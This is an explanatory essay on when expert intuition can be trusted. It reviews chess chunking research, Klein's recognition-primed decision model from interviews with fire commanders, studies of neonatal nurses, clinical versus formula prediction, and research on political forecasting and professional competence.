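# When expert intuition can be trusted and when experts miss a changed environment

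## What is expert intuition, and why is it disputed?

Expert intuition is the quick judgment that experienced people make in their own line of work without conscious reasoning. A fire commander senses danger in a burning house and orders the crew out. A stock picker looks over a company, feels certain that its shares will rise and buys them. The two may be equally experienced and equally confident, but there is much better reason to trust the commander. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), traced the difference to the settings in which they work. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. Buyers would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted a share's price, and the price would have moved, so the stock picker has little to learn from.

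An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without conscious awareness of the cues that produced it. A cue is an observable feature of a situation that a person can use to judge it, such as the colour of smoke or the feel of a floor. The validity of an environment is how well its cues predict outcomes or the results of actions, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Feedback is information about how a judgment turned out. A cook who tastes the sauce gets feedback within seconds. A recruiter may wait a year to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

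### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein came from opposing camps, but both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's earlier account of skilled intuition. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon introduced it with an imaginary gourmet cook in Singapore. When a friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven, she answers, then adds that she has no systematic rule and goes by intuition and experience. Simon thought this summed up the psychology of expertise rather well. He wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

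He compared expert intuition to recognising a friend. People do this at once, but they cannot list the features they used, or at least not well enough for a stranger to pick out the same person. They know that they have recognised someone, and what they know about the friend becomes available to them, but they are not aware of the process. On this view, it is not mysterious that an expert can know what to do without being able to explain how they know.

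Simon also described a mechanism that a programmer could build from productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". When a doctor notices certain symptoms, one production brings a diagnosis to mind. The diagnosis then meets the condition of another production, which brings up the prognosis and suitable treatments. Simon likened a large store of such rules to an indexed encyclopedia, but an encyclopedia full of wrong entries is just as quick to consult. Recognition explains why an intuition is fast and why the expert has difficulty explaining it, but not whether the stored answer is correct, which depends on how the expert learned it.

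Simon thought that experts also use analysis. A chess master in a tournament looks ahead through many possible continuations. When playing several weaker opponents at once, the same master moves quickly and relies almost entirely on recognising the weaknesses they create. Simon judged this rapid play to be only a little weaker than tournament play, and concluded that recognition makes up a large part of a master's skill.

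### The evidence from chess

Psychologists first studied this kind of recognition closely in chess players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that masters came up with good moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. He found no large difference in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they searched.

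De Groot did find a difference in memory. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, masters could set it up again almost perfectly, while players below master level did far worse. The masters' advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed randomly, so a generally better memory could not explain it.

William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in *Perception in Chess* (1973), partly because nobody had yet published the random-board results in detail. They tested a master, a strong amateur (rated Class A) and a beginner. Each saw a middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On random boards all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and playing strength made no difference.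 Three players is a very small sample, but the pattern matched de Groot's.

Chase and Simon explained chess masters' recall of positions with the idea of a chunk, a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as one unit. If a master recalls 20 or more pieces but short-term memory has room for only about five items, each item must hold four or five pieces. They timed the pauses between pieces as players put them down, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to defend each other, stand on adjacent squares, or share a colour or type. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related in these ways not much more often than chance. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three stock kinds: pawn chains, the usual shelter around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

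According to Kahneman and Klein, Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, built up over about a decade of serious play. Most later authors quote the lower number. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) describe the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and say it is roughly the size of a college-educated person's vocabulary.

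The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the figure far too high. He argued that it falls by half if one chunk can stand for the same arrangement in white or in black, and further if a pattern counts as the same wherever it appears on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images. Reflecting a position from left to right changes the pieces' locations but keeps every relation of attack and defence and, with rare exceptions, the position's value to each side. On Holding's view, players should remember the reflected position as well as the original, but the 25 players tested did worse on it. Masters placed 77% of the pieces correctly when left and right were as in the original game and 63% when they were reversed. Weaker players showed a smaller drop. A computer program whose chunks all specified exact squares showed about the same drop, on average, as the players.

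Gobet and Simon therefore rejected Holding's much smaller number. Their evidence is stronger for location than for colour. Swapping White and Black without reversing left and right did not reliably change the players' recall, and it lowered the program's recall by only about two percentage points, even though the program did store colours. Such a small effect does little to settle whether players store white and black versions separately.

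Later work also changed the theory behind the number. Masters recalled groups too large to be chunks of four or five pieces, and they remembered a position even when another task interrupted them. Gobet and Simon proposed that the most familiar chunks grow into templates, each with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typical of a well-known opening, and open slots that the player can quickly fill with details of the current game. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000), they built templates into a computer model and gave it 500 chunks to imitate Class A players, 10,000 to imitate the stronger class called experts, and 300,000 to imitate masters. They chose these sizes so that the model's recall would roughly match people's, and even the largest version did slightly worse than human masters. They acknowledged having no strong independent evidence of how many chunks a master has. The same paper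 corrected the older finding that strong players have no advantage on random boards. Strong players do have a small advantage, probably because a larger store of chunks is more likely to contain a pattern that turns up by chance.

So the estimate of 50,000 could be off by a factor of several, and is best read as "a great many". The finding about location matters more for what follows. A mirrored position poses the same chess problem, but masters remember it less well because the patterns in their memory are tied to the places where they usually occur. Memory for positions is also different from skill at the game. Richard Larrick and Daniel Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat this memory as a by-product of something more important, the master's understanding of how countless games have moved from one position to the next.

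### Two traditions and two standards

Psychologists who accept all of this still disagree about how far to trust experts, and for decades the two sides have worked in separate research traditions. One is naturalistic decision making, the study of how skilled people make decisions in real work settings. It grew out of the chess research and Klein's interviews with fire commanders. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the US Navy responded by funding research on decisions under stress. The next year about 30 researchers, who between them had studied firefighters, military officers and nuclear plant controllers, held the field's founding meeting to compare findings. Researchers in this tradition watch experts at work and interview them closely about particular incidents, hoping to identify cues that the experts use but cannot readily name.

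Heuristics and biases is the study of systematic errors in intuitive judgment. Its scepticism about experts goes back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Kahneman read the book as a young army psychologist and later developed the approach with Amos Tversky, largely through controlled experiments. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that answers a hard question by answering an easier one. For example, most people who are told that a student named Julie read fluently at the age of four immediately guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading. The guess comes as effortlessly as a chess master's move, but it isn't based on any experience of predicting grades, and early reading is only weakly related to them.

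Researchers in naturalistic decision making therefore tend to study intuitions that come from long practice, while researchers in heuristics and biases tend to study those that come from shortcuts. The two groups also judge experts by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually compare them with the best practitioners in the field, as identified by colleagues. If firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under one captain than under another, the first captain counts as an expert. Heuristics and biases researchers prefer to compare experts with the best anyone could have done with the same information. They take a few measurable facts about past cases, find the weights that best predict the known outcomes, and apply the resulting formula to new cases. An expert who had the same facts but predicted less accurately than the formula has fallen short of what was possible.

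An expert can be skilled and still predict less accurately than a formula. Suppose a trainee correctly predicts whether a patient will relapse in 60 of 100 cases, an experienced clinician in 70 and a formula in 75. The clinician's lead over the trainee shows real skill, but the formula's higher score shows that the clinician wasted some of the information in the patients' files. Kahneman and Klein make this point, which removes much of the apparent contradiction between their fields.

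Neither standard suits every case. The best practitioner in a field may still have no skill if the field has none to learn. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. They therefore define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce, since luck alone will produce some good results. The drawback of the formula is that building one takes a large set of similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and some confidence that the list of variables is right. Hospital records may provide all this, but a fire commander's work generally does not, so the experts Klein admired have seldom been compared with a formula, as Kahneman's were.

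The two groups have also had little contact. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong sorted research on expertise into four "silos", including these two traditions, that mostly ignore one another. The joint paper by Kahneman and Klein was one of the few exceptions he could name. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree but mostly agreed, since both thought that trust should depend on the validity of the environment and on the person's chance to learn it. Their remaining differences were largely a matter of temperament. Kahneman admitted that he enjoyed the comeuppance of overconfident pseudo-experts, and Klein that he enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic procedures fail.

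### How an environment can change

Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid when the relationships between its cues and later events are stable. A changed environment is one where those relationships held long enough for someone to learn a skill but no longer hold. If intuition is recognition, the expert's memory will keep supplying answers that suited the earlier conditions.

New cues may appear. A driver who learned in a small town might move to a city with trams, where rails, bells and a separate set of signals carry information the driver never learned to use. The driver's old habits may still be sound, but they don't take these new cues into account.

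The meaning of a familiar cue may change. Pedestrians who grew up among petrol engines learned that a quiet street was probably empty. Electric cars are much quieter at low speed, so silence is now a less reliable sign that it is safe to cross.

Or the frequencies of outcomes may change while each outcome looks the same as before. Suppose that in an ordinary month, 90 of every 100 children with a cough have a cold and ten have influenza, and that nine of the colds and eight of the influenza cases come with a high fever. A parent who sees a cough with a high fever and thinks it is only a cold will be right just over half the time, in nine cases out of 17. During an outbreak, half of the 100 children have influenza. If each illness causes a high fever as often as before, five of the colds and 40 of the influenza cases will come with one, and the parent's judgment will be wrong eight times out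 of nine.

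## How do experienced people decide without comparing options?

Fire commanders rarely have time for the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one against a set of criteria and choosing the highest total. In 1985 the US Army paid Gary Klein and two colleagues to find out what commanders do instead, because soldiers also have to make quick decisions on which lives depend. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reported that the commanders hardly ever compared options. They usually thought of one thing to do and did it. The researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two options and compare those, and had thought even this a radical prediction.

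### The fireground study

The researchers interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, all had at least 12, and 16 were chiefs. Most described a single incident that was unusual or had tested their command. A few described more than one, for a total of 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

These officers counted as experts because of their rank and long service, and some departments chose which ones the researchers could meet. Nobody measured how well the officers fought fires, and there was no group of beginners to compare them with. So the study can describe how senior commanders think, but it can't show that experience improved their decisions.

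Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back over it to build a timeline of what happened, what the officer could see and what the officer knew at each stage, and asked about the decisions along the way.

The officers thought they had simply done what the situation called for, without making any decisions. The researchers therefore defined a decision point as any moment when the officer could have acted differently, whether or not an alternative had come to mind. To find these moments, they asked what else the officer could have done. The officers usually said nothing else was possible, so the researchers asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. They counted a moment as a decision point if they could identify at least two possible actions. This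 produced 156 decision points, about five per incident. Klein and colleagues call this part of the analysis "largely inferential".

They sorted the 156 decision points by how the officer had arrived at the action. They counted one fire, at an oil pumping station, separately because it was so unlike the rest.

| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
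|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 (12%) |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Coding took three to seven hours per incident and was fairly informal. Colleagues read and criticised one another's work, but no two people independently coded the same incident to check whether they agreed. The published figures are also sometimes inconsistent. The report gives 18 comparisons in one place and 16 in another, and it puts deliberation at roughly 59% of the pumping station decisions, although its table shows eight out of 22. Errors of this size would not overturn a result of 127 against 18. A more serious worry is that the total depends on how hard the interviewers looked for alternatives. If they had left out the moments when the officer could think of no other action, there would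 have been far fewer decision points, and comparisons would have made up a larger share of them.

When officers did compare options, they decided on the basis of a single consideration, such as safety or speed. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder over the remains of the staircase because it was safer. Another, checking houses near a gas leak, could break into an empty one or look for a key. He decided not to break in because he didn't want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

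The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular fires they remembered, but they found only three examples. In one, a commander noticed a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back. Otherwise, the officers had seen so many similar fires that the individual cases had merged into a general idea, which Klein and his colleagues called a prototype. A prototype of a house fire, for example, included the usual layout and the usual way to fight it. Commanders use prototypes as chess masters use stored patterns of pieces.

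The pumping station fire gives some idea of what happens when commanders don't recognize the kind of situation they face. A tank of oil had ruptured and caught fire in the middle of winter, and fire companies from six small towns came to fight it. They had never seen anything like it, and the site had no water and very little foam. They argued over what to do for two days, then took the third day off to plan. The fire took a week to contain, largely thanks to consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what was needed. One commander said that before the consultants came, "our heads were like stone." The commanders had long experience with other kinds of fire, but in this one they fell back on listing and weighing options. This is only one fire, and committees might debate more in any case, but it fits the idea that recognition depends on having met the same kind of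 situation before.

### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model from these interviews. In this model, an experienced person recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one workable action and checks it by imagining it carried out.

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, lists what a person gains by recognising a situation. At an ordinary house fire, the commander knows which cues matter, such as the colour of the smoke, and which to ignore. The commander also has expectancies, or ideas about what should happen next if this reading is correct. For example, if the water is reaching the base of the fire, the smoke should turn white within a minute or so. The commander can also tell which goals seem sensible, which might mean saving the house or only the houses next door. Finally, a typical action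 comes to mind, such as taking a hose in through the front door.

If there is any doubt about the action, the commander imagines it being carried out in this particular building. If the imagined action works, the commander gives the order. If something goes wrong, the commander looks for a way to fix it. If there is no fix, the commander turns to the next most typical action and checks it the same way. The commander never compares two options to decide which is better. Adriaan de Groot had seen chess masters do something similar when they picked a favourite move and explored it more and more deeply to see whether it worked.

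The commander is looking for an action that will work, not necessarily the best one. Herbert Simon had called this satisficing, but had not explained how people could find a good enough option without first producing a long list. In the RPD model, experience makes a good option come to mind first. This method also helps in an emergency because the commander always has an action ready, whereas someone halfway through scoring five options has nothing to act on yet.

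Klein describes three versions of the process. In the simplest, which he thinks is probably the most common, the person recognises the situation and acts. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, tells of a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. Klein asked him why, at his last fire, he had taken the hose inside when spraying water from the street would have been safer. He replied that he obviously had to go in, since water from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure of the house and the distance to neighbouring houses, but had not thought of himself as having a choice.

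The second version, which Klein added some years after the original study, applies when the person isn't sure what is going on, either from the start or because something happens that doesn't fit. The person looks for a story that explains the evidence and, if two stories fit, judges which is more plausible. In one fire from the study, at a plastics factory, smoke was coming from the front of the building, so the commander took it for a simple fire and aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn white. When it hadn't after about 30 seconds, he concluded that the fire was further inside. Firefighters on the roof then reported that it felt spongy towards the back. Any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, so he went up to feel it himself, then ordered everyone off. The fire was bigger than he had thought and was probably burning right beneath them. In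 this version the person may compare two explanations, but once the right one is clear, they usually know what to do without comparing options.

In the third version, the person knows what is happening but has doubts about the action, so they imagine carrying it out before they act.

### A rescue from a highway sign

The clearest example of the third version in the fireground study was a rescue. One winter evening, a squad answered a call about a woman threatening to jump from a highway overpass. When they arrived, she had already fallen onto the metal supports of a road sign above the traffic and was lying across them, face down and barely conscious. Two of the squad climbed out and held her arms and legs.

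The lieutenant in charge had to secure her before she slipped. He first thought of a Kingsley harness, the standard equipment for the job. It fastens at the front, so he imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would put all three of them in danger. He then imagined attaching it from behind, but decided that this would strain her back too much. Next he considered the other standard device, a Howd strap, but it also fastens at the front, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has one buckle and goes on easily from behind. He called for the belt less than a minute after reaching the scene.

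He had considered four options one at a time, starting with the most usual and ending with one he had never known anyone use in such a rescue. As the model predicts, he rejected each of the first three because he could picture a problem with it, without ranking it against the others.

The belt didn't hold her, because ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat and the woman was slim. As she began to slide off the bars, the lieutenant had his crew guide her down with the belt, and she slipped through it. He had earlier sent a ladder truck to the road below, and the firefighters at the top of its ladder caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. The idea had not come to mind because firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool.

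The rescue shows two ways the process can fail. Imagining an action reveals only the problems the person thinks to include. The lieutenant pictured the strain on the woman's back, but not the size of her waist. And a good option that doesn't come to mind never gets checked. A longer list of options might have included the rope, but drawing it up would have taken time, and the woman was already slipping.

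### The limits of the interviews

Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders decide. They did not grade the decisions, though they mention finding errors of judgment in some of the incidents. In one, a captain discovered a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building. He recognised it as a fire climbing a vertical shaft, which firefighters should attack from above, and sent in a hose. Three hoses went in within a few minutes, each to a higher floor than the last, and each time the crew reported that the fire was already there. When he saw flames on the top floor, he gave up trying to contain the fire and turned to getting the residents out, which he had not considered at the start. The study's figures count quick decisions the same way whether the commander read the situation rightly or wrongly. They therefore show that experts rarely compare options, but not whether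 experts are right not to.

Klein later searched a database of decisions for those labelled poor and found 25. He attributed most of them to lack of experience and a smaller number to missing information. In a third group, the person had misread the situation and explained away each sign of the mistake. This list of causes is useful, but it can't be used to estimate how often experienced people go wrong, because that would also require counting their good decisions.

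The best-known incident in the study concerns a captain who took a crew into a house to put out what looked like a routine fire at the back. The water had little effect, and the room was very hot yet strangely quiet. The captain ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The fire was in the basement, directly below them, and the floor soon collapsed. He put the decision down to a "sixth sense". The researchers thought it more likely that he had reconsidered because the fire didn't match his expectations, since a fire that hot should have been loud and should have cooled when he sprayed it.

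But the captain was describing something that had happened ten years earlier, and the report's two accounts of it don't quite match. In the main text, the floor fell within a minute of the evacuation. In the fuller account in the appendix, the captain was still inside, looking for a man he thought was missing, and escaped through a window. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether he sensed something wrong. But the explanation depends on exactly what he noticed before he gave the order, and what he learned afterwards could easily have shaped his memory of that. Most of the incidents were more recent, and over half had taken place within the previous year.

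The researchers knew that psychologists had good reasons to distrust people's accounts of their own thinking, so they took precautions. They asked officers what they had seen and heard at a given moment rather than simply why they had acted. They also looked for evidence of comparison first, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they couldn't find any. If the officers had been trying to please the interviewers, they would have reported more comparisons, but they firmly denied making them. This is a good reason to doubt that leading questions produced the result. However, people can only report what they were aware of. If recognition happens outside awareness, several options may have competed in the officer's memory before one reached consciousness. The interviews therefore support only the claim that commanders rarely compare options consciously. Klein and his colleagues were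 also modest about their findings, and offered the model as a hypothesis for others to test.

Later studies relied less on memory. Researchers watched airline crews deal with emergencies in a flight simulator, and watched British Army officers and US Navy technicians work through simulated exercises. Klein reports that these people also rarely compared options. He also summarises field studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, wildland firefighters and military planners, in which the RPD model accounted for between 50% and 95% of experienced people's decisions, so as many as half were made in some other way.

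Klein suggests that recognition suits experienced people who are short of time and face changing conditions and unclear goals. Comparing options makes more sense when the people deciding are new to the task, have to justify the choice to others or settle a disagreement, or need the best option rather than a workable one. His example is the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s, where a formal comparison worked well. There was no hurry, the problem wasn't changing, and the police and the public wanted different things from the bullet.

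### Is the first option a good one?

The model depends on experienced people thinking of a reasonable action first. A page on Klein's website, *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, calls this the model's "most critical assertion". If experienced people thought of bad actions first, they would have to work through several before finding a good one, and would do better to compare a list of options. The assertion is hard to test at a fire, because nobody can go back and see how another action would have turned out. It is easier to test in chess, where strong players can judge every possible move.

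Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, asked 16 skilled players to think aloud while they looked for a good move in each of four difficult positions. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned in each position, even if the player later chose another. The positions came from games that panels of grandmasters had already analysed, awarding points to the moves they considered playable. Only 20 of the 124 legal moves had earned points, but 41 of the players' 64 first moves were among them. Picking legal moves at random would have produced about ten.

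So the first moves were far better than chance, but chance is a low standard. The players themselves rated most of the legal moves as poor, and anyone who knows enough to avoid throwing away a piece will do better than a random choice. The grandmasters also rejected 23 of the first moves, more than a third, so imagining the action and checking it before acting is an important part of the process.

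A harder test is whether people's first ideas are better than their own later ones. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, tested this in handball, where a player with the ball has a moment to shoot or pass to one of several teammates. They showed players scenes from attacks and asked for the first option that came to mind, then for any others, and finally for the best of them. The players chose their first option more than 60% of the time, and first options tended to be better than later ones. Johnson and Raab proposed that options come to mind roughly in order of how well they fit the situation, and that players therefore stop after a few and go with the first, a rule they called take-the-first. If they are right, thinking for longer can do harm, because it produces worse options that the player may then choose. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and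 Option-Generation Strategies*, followed handball players of different skill levels for two years, also tracking their eye movements, and found that the better players had better first options.

Take-the-first involves a stronger claim than the RPD model. Klein's commanders need only a first option that will work, and look for a second only if it won't, whereas the first option that Johnson and Raab's players think of is better than the others they could have thought of.

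Two recent chess studies suggest that this stronger claim holds only for very good players. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players in three groups based on Elo rating, a score calculated from results against other rated players: masters (2,400 or higher), a middle group (2,000 to 2,399) and a lowest group (under 2,000). Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, another 45 seconds to write down other candidates and then four minutes to make a final choice. The masters' first moves were better than their second and third. In the other two groups, the order made no reliable difference. The weaker players also improved with more time, while the masters did just as well after 15 seconds. This last comparison is suggestive at best, because the study had only ten masters and four positions, and the difference between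 the groups did not reach statistical significance.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, March 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment using the same four positions and 92 players, most of them well below master level. These players ended up choosing the first move they thought of only 37% of the time, and their first moves were not reliably better than their second, third or fourth. The paper concludes that their quick choices were no worse than their considered ones, but its averages suggest they were worse. On a five-point scale, the moves scored 2.3 under time pressure and 2.9 without it.

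These players would easily beat a casual player, and many had played in tournaments for years. Yet their first idea was little better than their second. If the same is true in other fields, a competent person's first idea may be reasonable, but they need much more skill before they can safely act on it without considering others.

### The nurses who saw infections coming

The chess and handball studies show how good people's first options are, but not which cues bring those options to mind. The best-known study of these cues took place in a neonatal intensive care unit, where premature and sick newborns can develop infections that kill them quickly. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed experienced nurses who could tell that a baby was becoming infected before blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew.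 The researchers then took them through particular cases in detail, as Klein had done with the fire commanders, and listed the cues they had used. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

A nurse trained on adult wards could therefore have looked at the same baby and drawn the wrong conclusion. The skill came from experience with newborns, which general medical knowledge could not have replaced. Researchers later confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and used them to train new staff. A related study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), used interviews with nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease in newborns, and drew out more knowledge missing from the textbooks.

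These findings are easier to verify than the fire commanders' stories in one respect: a blood test shows whether a baby has an infection, regardless of what the nurse believed, while nobody can check what a captain sensed in a burning house ten years ago. But the study still began with nurses' memories, and a nurse is more likely to remember a baby who turned out to be ill than one who caused an hour of worry and was fine. To know how far a doctor should rely on a nurse's alarm, researchers would also need to count the false alarms and the infections that no nurse noticed.

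## In which kinds of work does experience fail to produce good judgment?

Clinical psychologists were among the first professionals to have both their right and wrong predictions counted. Paul Meehl's 1954 monograph drew on about 20 studies to compare clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic performance, relapse and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study, according to Kahneman and Klein.

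Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians became absorbed in the individual case and forgot how common each outcome was. Suppose five of the 100 patients on a ward will become violent. A clinician who predicts violence for 20 of the patients must be wrong about at least 15, however convincing each case seems.

William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review in 2000. It covered 136 comparisons between formulas and clinicians, most from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 and the clinicians in eight, while the other 65 showed no clear difference. Formulas did much better on tasks such as diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

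In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl described the formula as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgment. That is true of 128 of the 136 studies in Grove's review, but about half of those 128 were ties. A hospital might reasonably choose the formula in a tie because it costs less, but a tie doesn't show that the clinicians judged badly. The review also left out predictions that weren't about people, such as weather forecasts, so its totals can't be applied to experts in general.

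### How a copy can beat the original

The people who built most of these formulas knew how earlier cases had turned out, which gave the formulas an advantage. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested formulas without this advantage. He used data Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every patient from least to most psychotic using only their scores.

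For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on 11 MMPI scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. The resulting formula imitated the psychologist and contained no information about the true diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When he built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

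The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist might give the same profile an eight in the morning and a five when tired. Nothing about the patient has changed, so the difference is unrelated to the diagnosis and can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula keeps the psychologist's general approach but gives the same profile the same score every time.

Goldberg also showed when this gain is large enough to matter. He measured accuracy as a correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The accuracy of the imitating formula is

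*G* × *R*ₑ

where *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores and *G* is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best sum. The psychologist's own accuracy is

*G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *N*

where *R*ₛ is how closely the ratings follow the psychologist's own formula. *N* is whatever the psychologist gains from valid reasoning that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something different in combination.

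For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was 0.31. *R*ₛ was 0.77, which lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, and *N* raised it by about 0.04, for a final accuracy of 0.28. The psychologists did see something the formulas missed, but it improved their accuracy less than departing from their own rule reduced it.

Random variation may not account for the whole loss. A psychologist who consistently read too much into a particular pair of scores would also depart from the formula. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings raised accuracy to 0.35, and a formula built to imitate the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A lot of random error in the individual ratings would explain this, since averaging cancels it out, but averaging would also cancel habits peculiar to one person. Kahneman and Klein favour random variation as the explanation,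 and cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth that found the same advantage for formulas that imitate judges across many other judgment tasks.

The gap between 0.28 and 0.31 is small. A rule that simply added three of the scores and subtracted two others did better than the psychologists, reaching 0.44.

### Forecasting politics

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a similar test that Philip Tetlock ran on people who study politics for a living. He gave them questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. The project ran for almost 20 years so that he could see which outcomes occurred.

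Later accounts differ on how badly the experts did. Kahneman and Klein say they were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler say they were marginally better than novices. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, says that ordinary citizens who followed the news routinely beat the experts. On any of these accounts, a career spent studying politics added very little accuracy.

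Kahneman and Klein concluded that forecasting large-scale historical developments is impossible. They asked readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

Tetlock's later work complicates this conclusion. He helped found the Good Judgment Project, which entered teams in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Some of its volunteers were extremely good forecasters, and others could learn their methods. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. They also benefited from training in probability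 and from working in teams, and they spent more time revising their forecasts. Knowledge of politics was therefore useful, at least to people who made many forecasts and learned how each one turned out. But most of the tournament's questions concerned the next year or less, so its results don't show that anyone can forecast events decades ahead.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following five, ten and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly and rarely to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Kahneman and Klein's conclusion therefore seems too broad, because expertise can improve some political forecasts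 even over long periods.

### Shanteau's two lists

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) reviewed the evidence on many professions and sorted them into two lists by how well their experienced members performed. Three professions appeared on both lists.

| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
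| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The professions where experts do well mostly involve judging things, while those where they do poorly mostly involve predicting what people will do. Shanteau also noted that experts were more likely to perform well when the thing they were judging stayed the same, when similar problems came up repeatedly, and when they found out whether they had been right. It also helped if a problem could be broken into parts and analysed objectively.

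Shanteau thought much of the disagreement among psychologists about experts arose because they had studied different professions. Decision researchers had mainly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had mainly studied fields such as physics, and each group had drawn general conclusions about expertise from the professions it studied.

His features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. A sample of grain stays the same while an inspector examines it, but it is also easy to measure and much like the last one. Weather forecasting is a useful exception, because the weather changes constantly and forecasters still predict it well. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate. Human forecasters beat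 a computer model then in operational use and roughly matched a statistical formula. Accuracy varied far more between forecasting tasks than between forecasters. Experts can evidently judge a changeable subject well when there are good cues to what it will do next.

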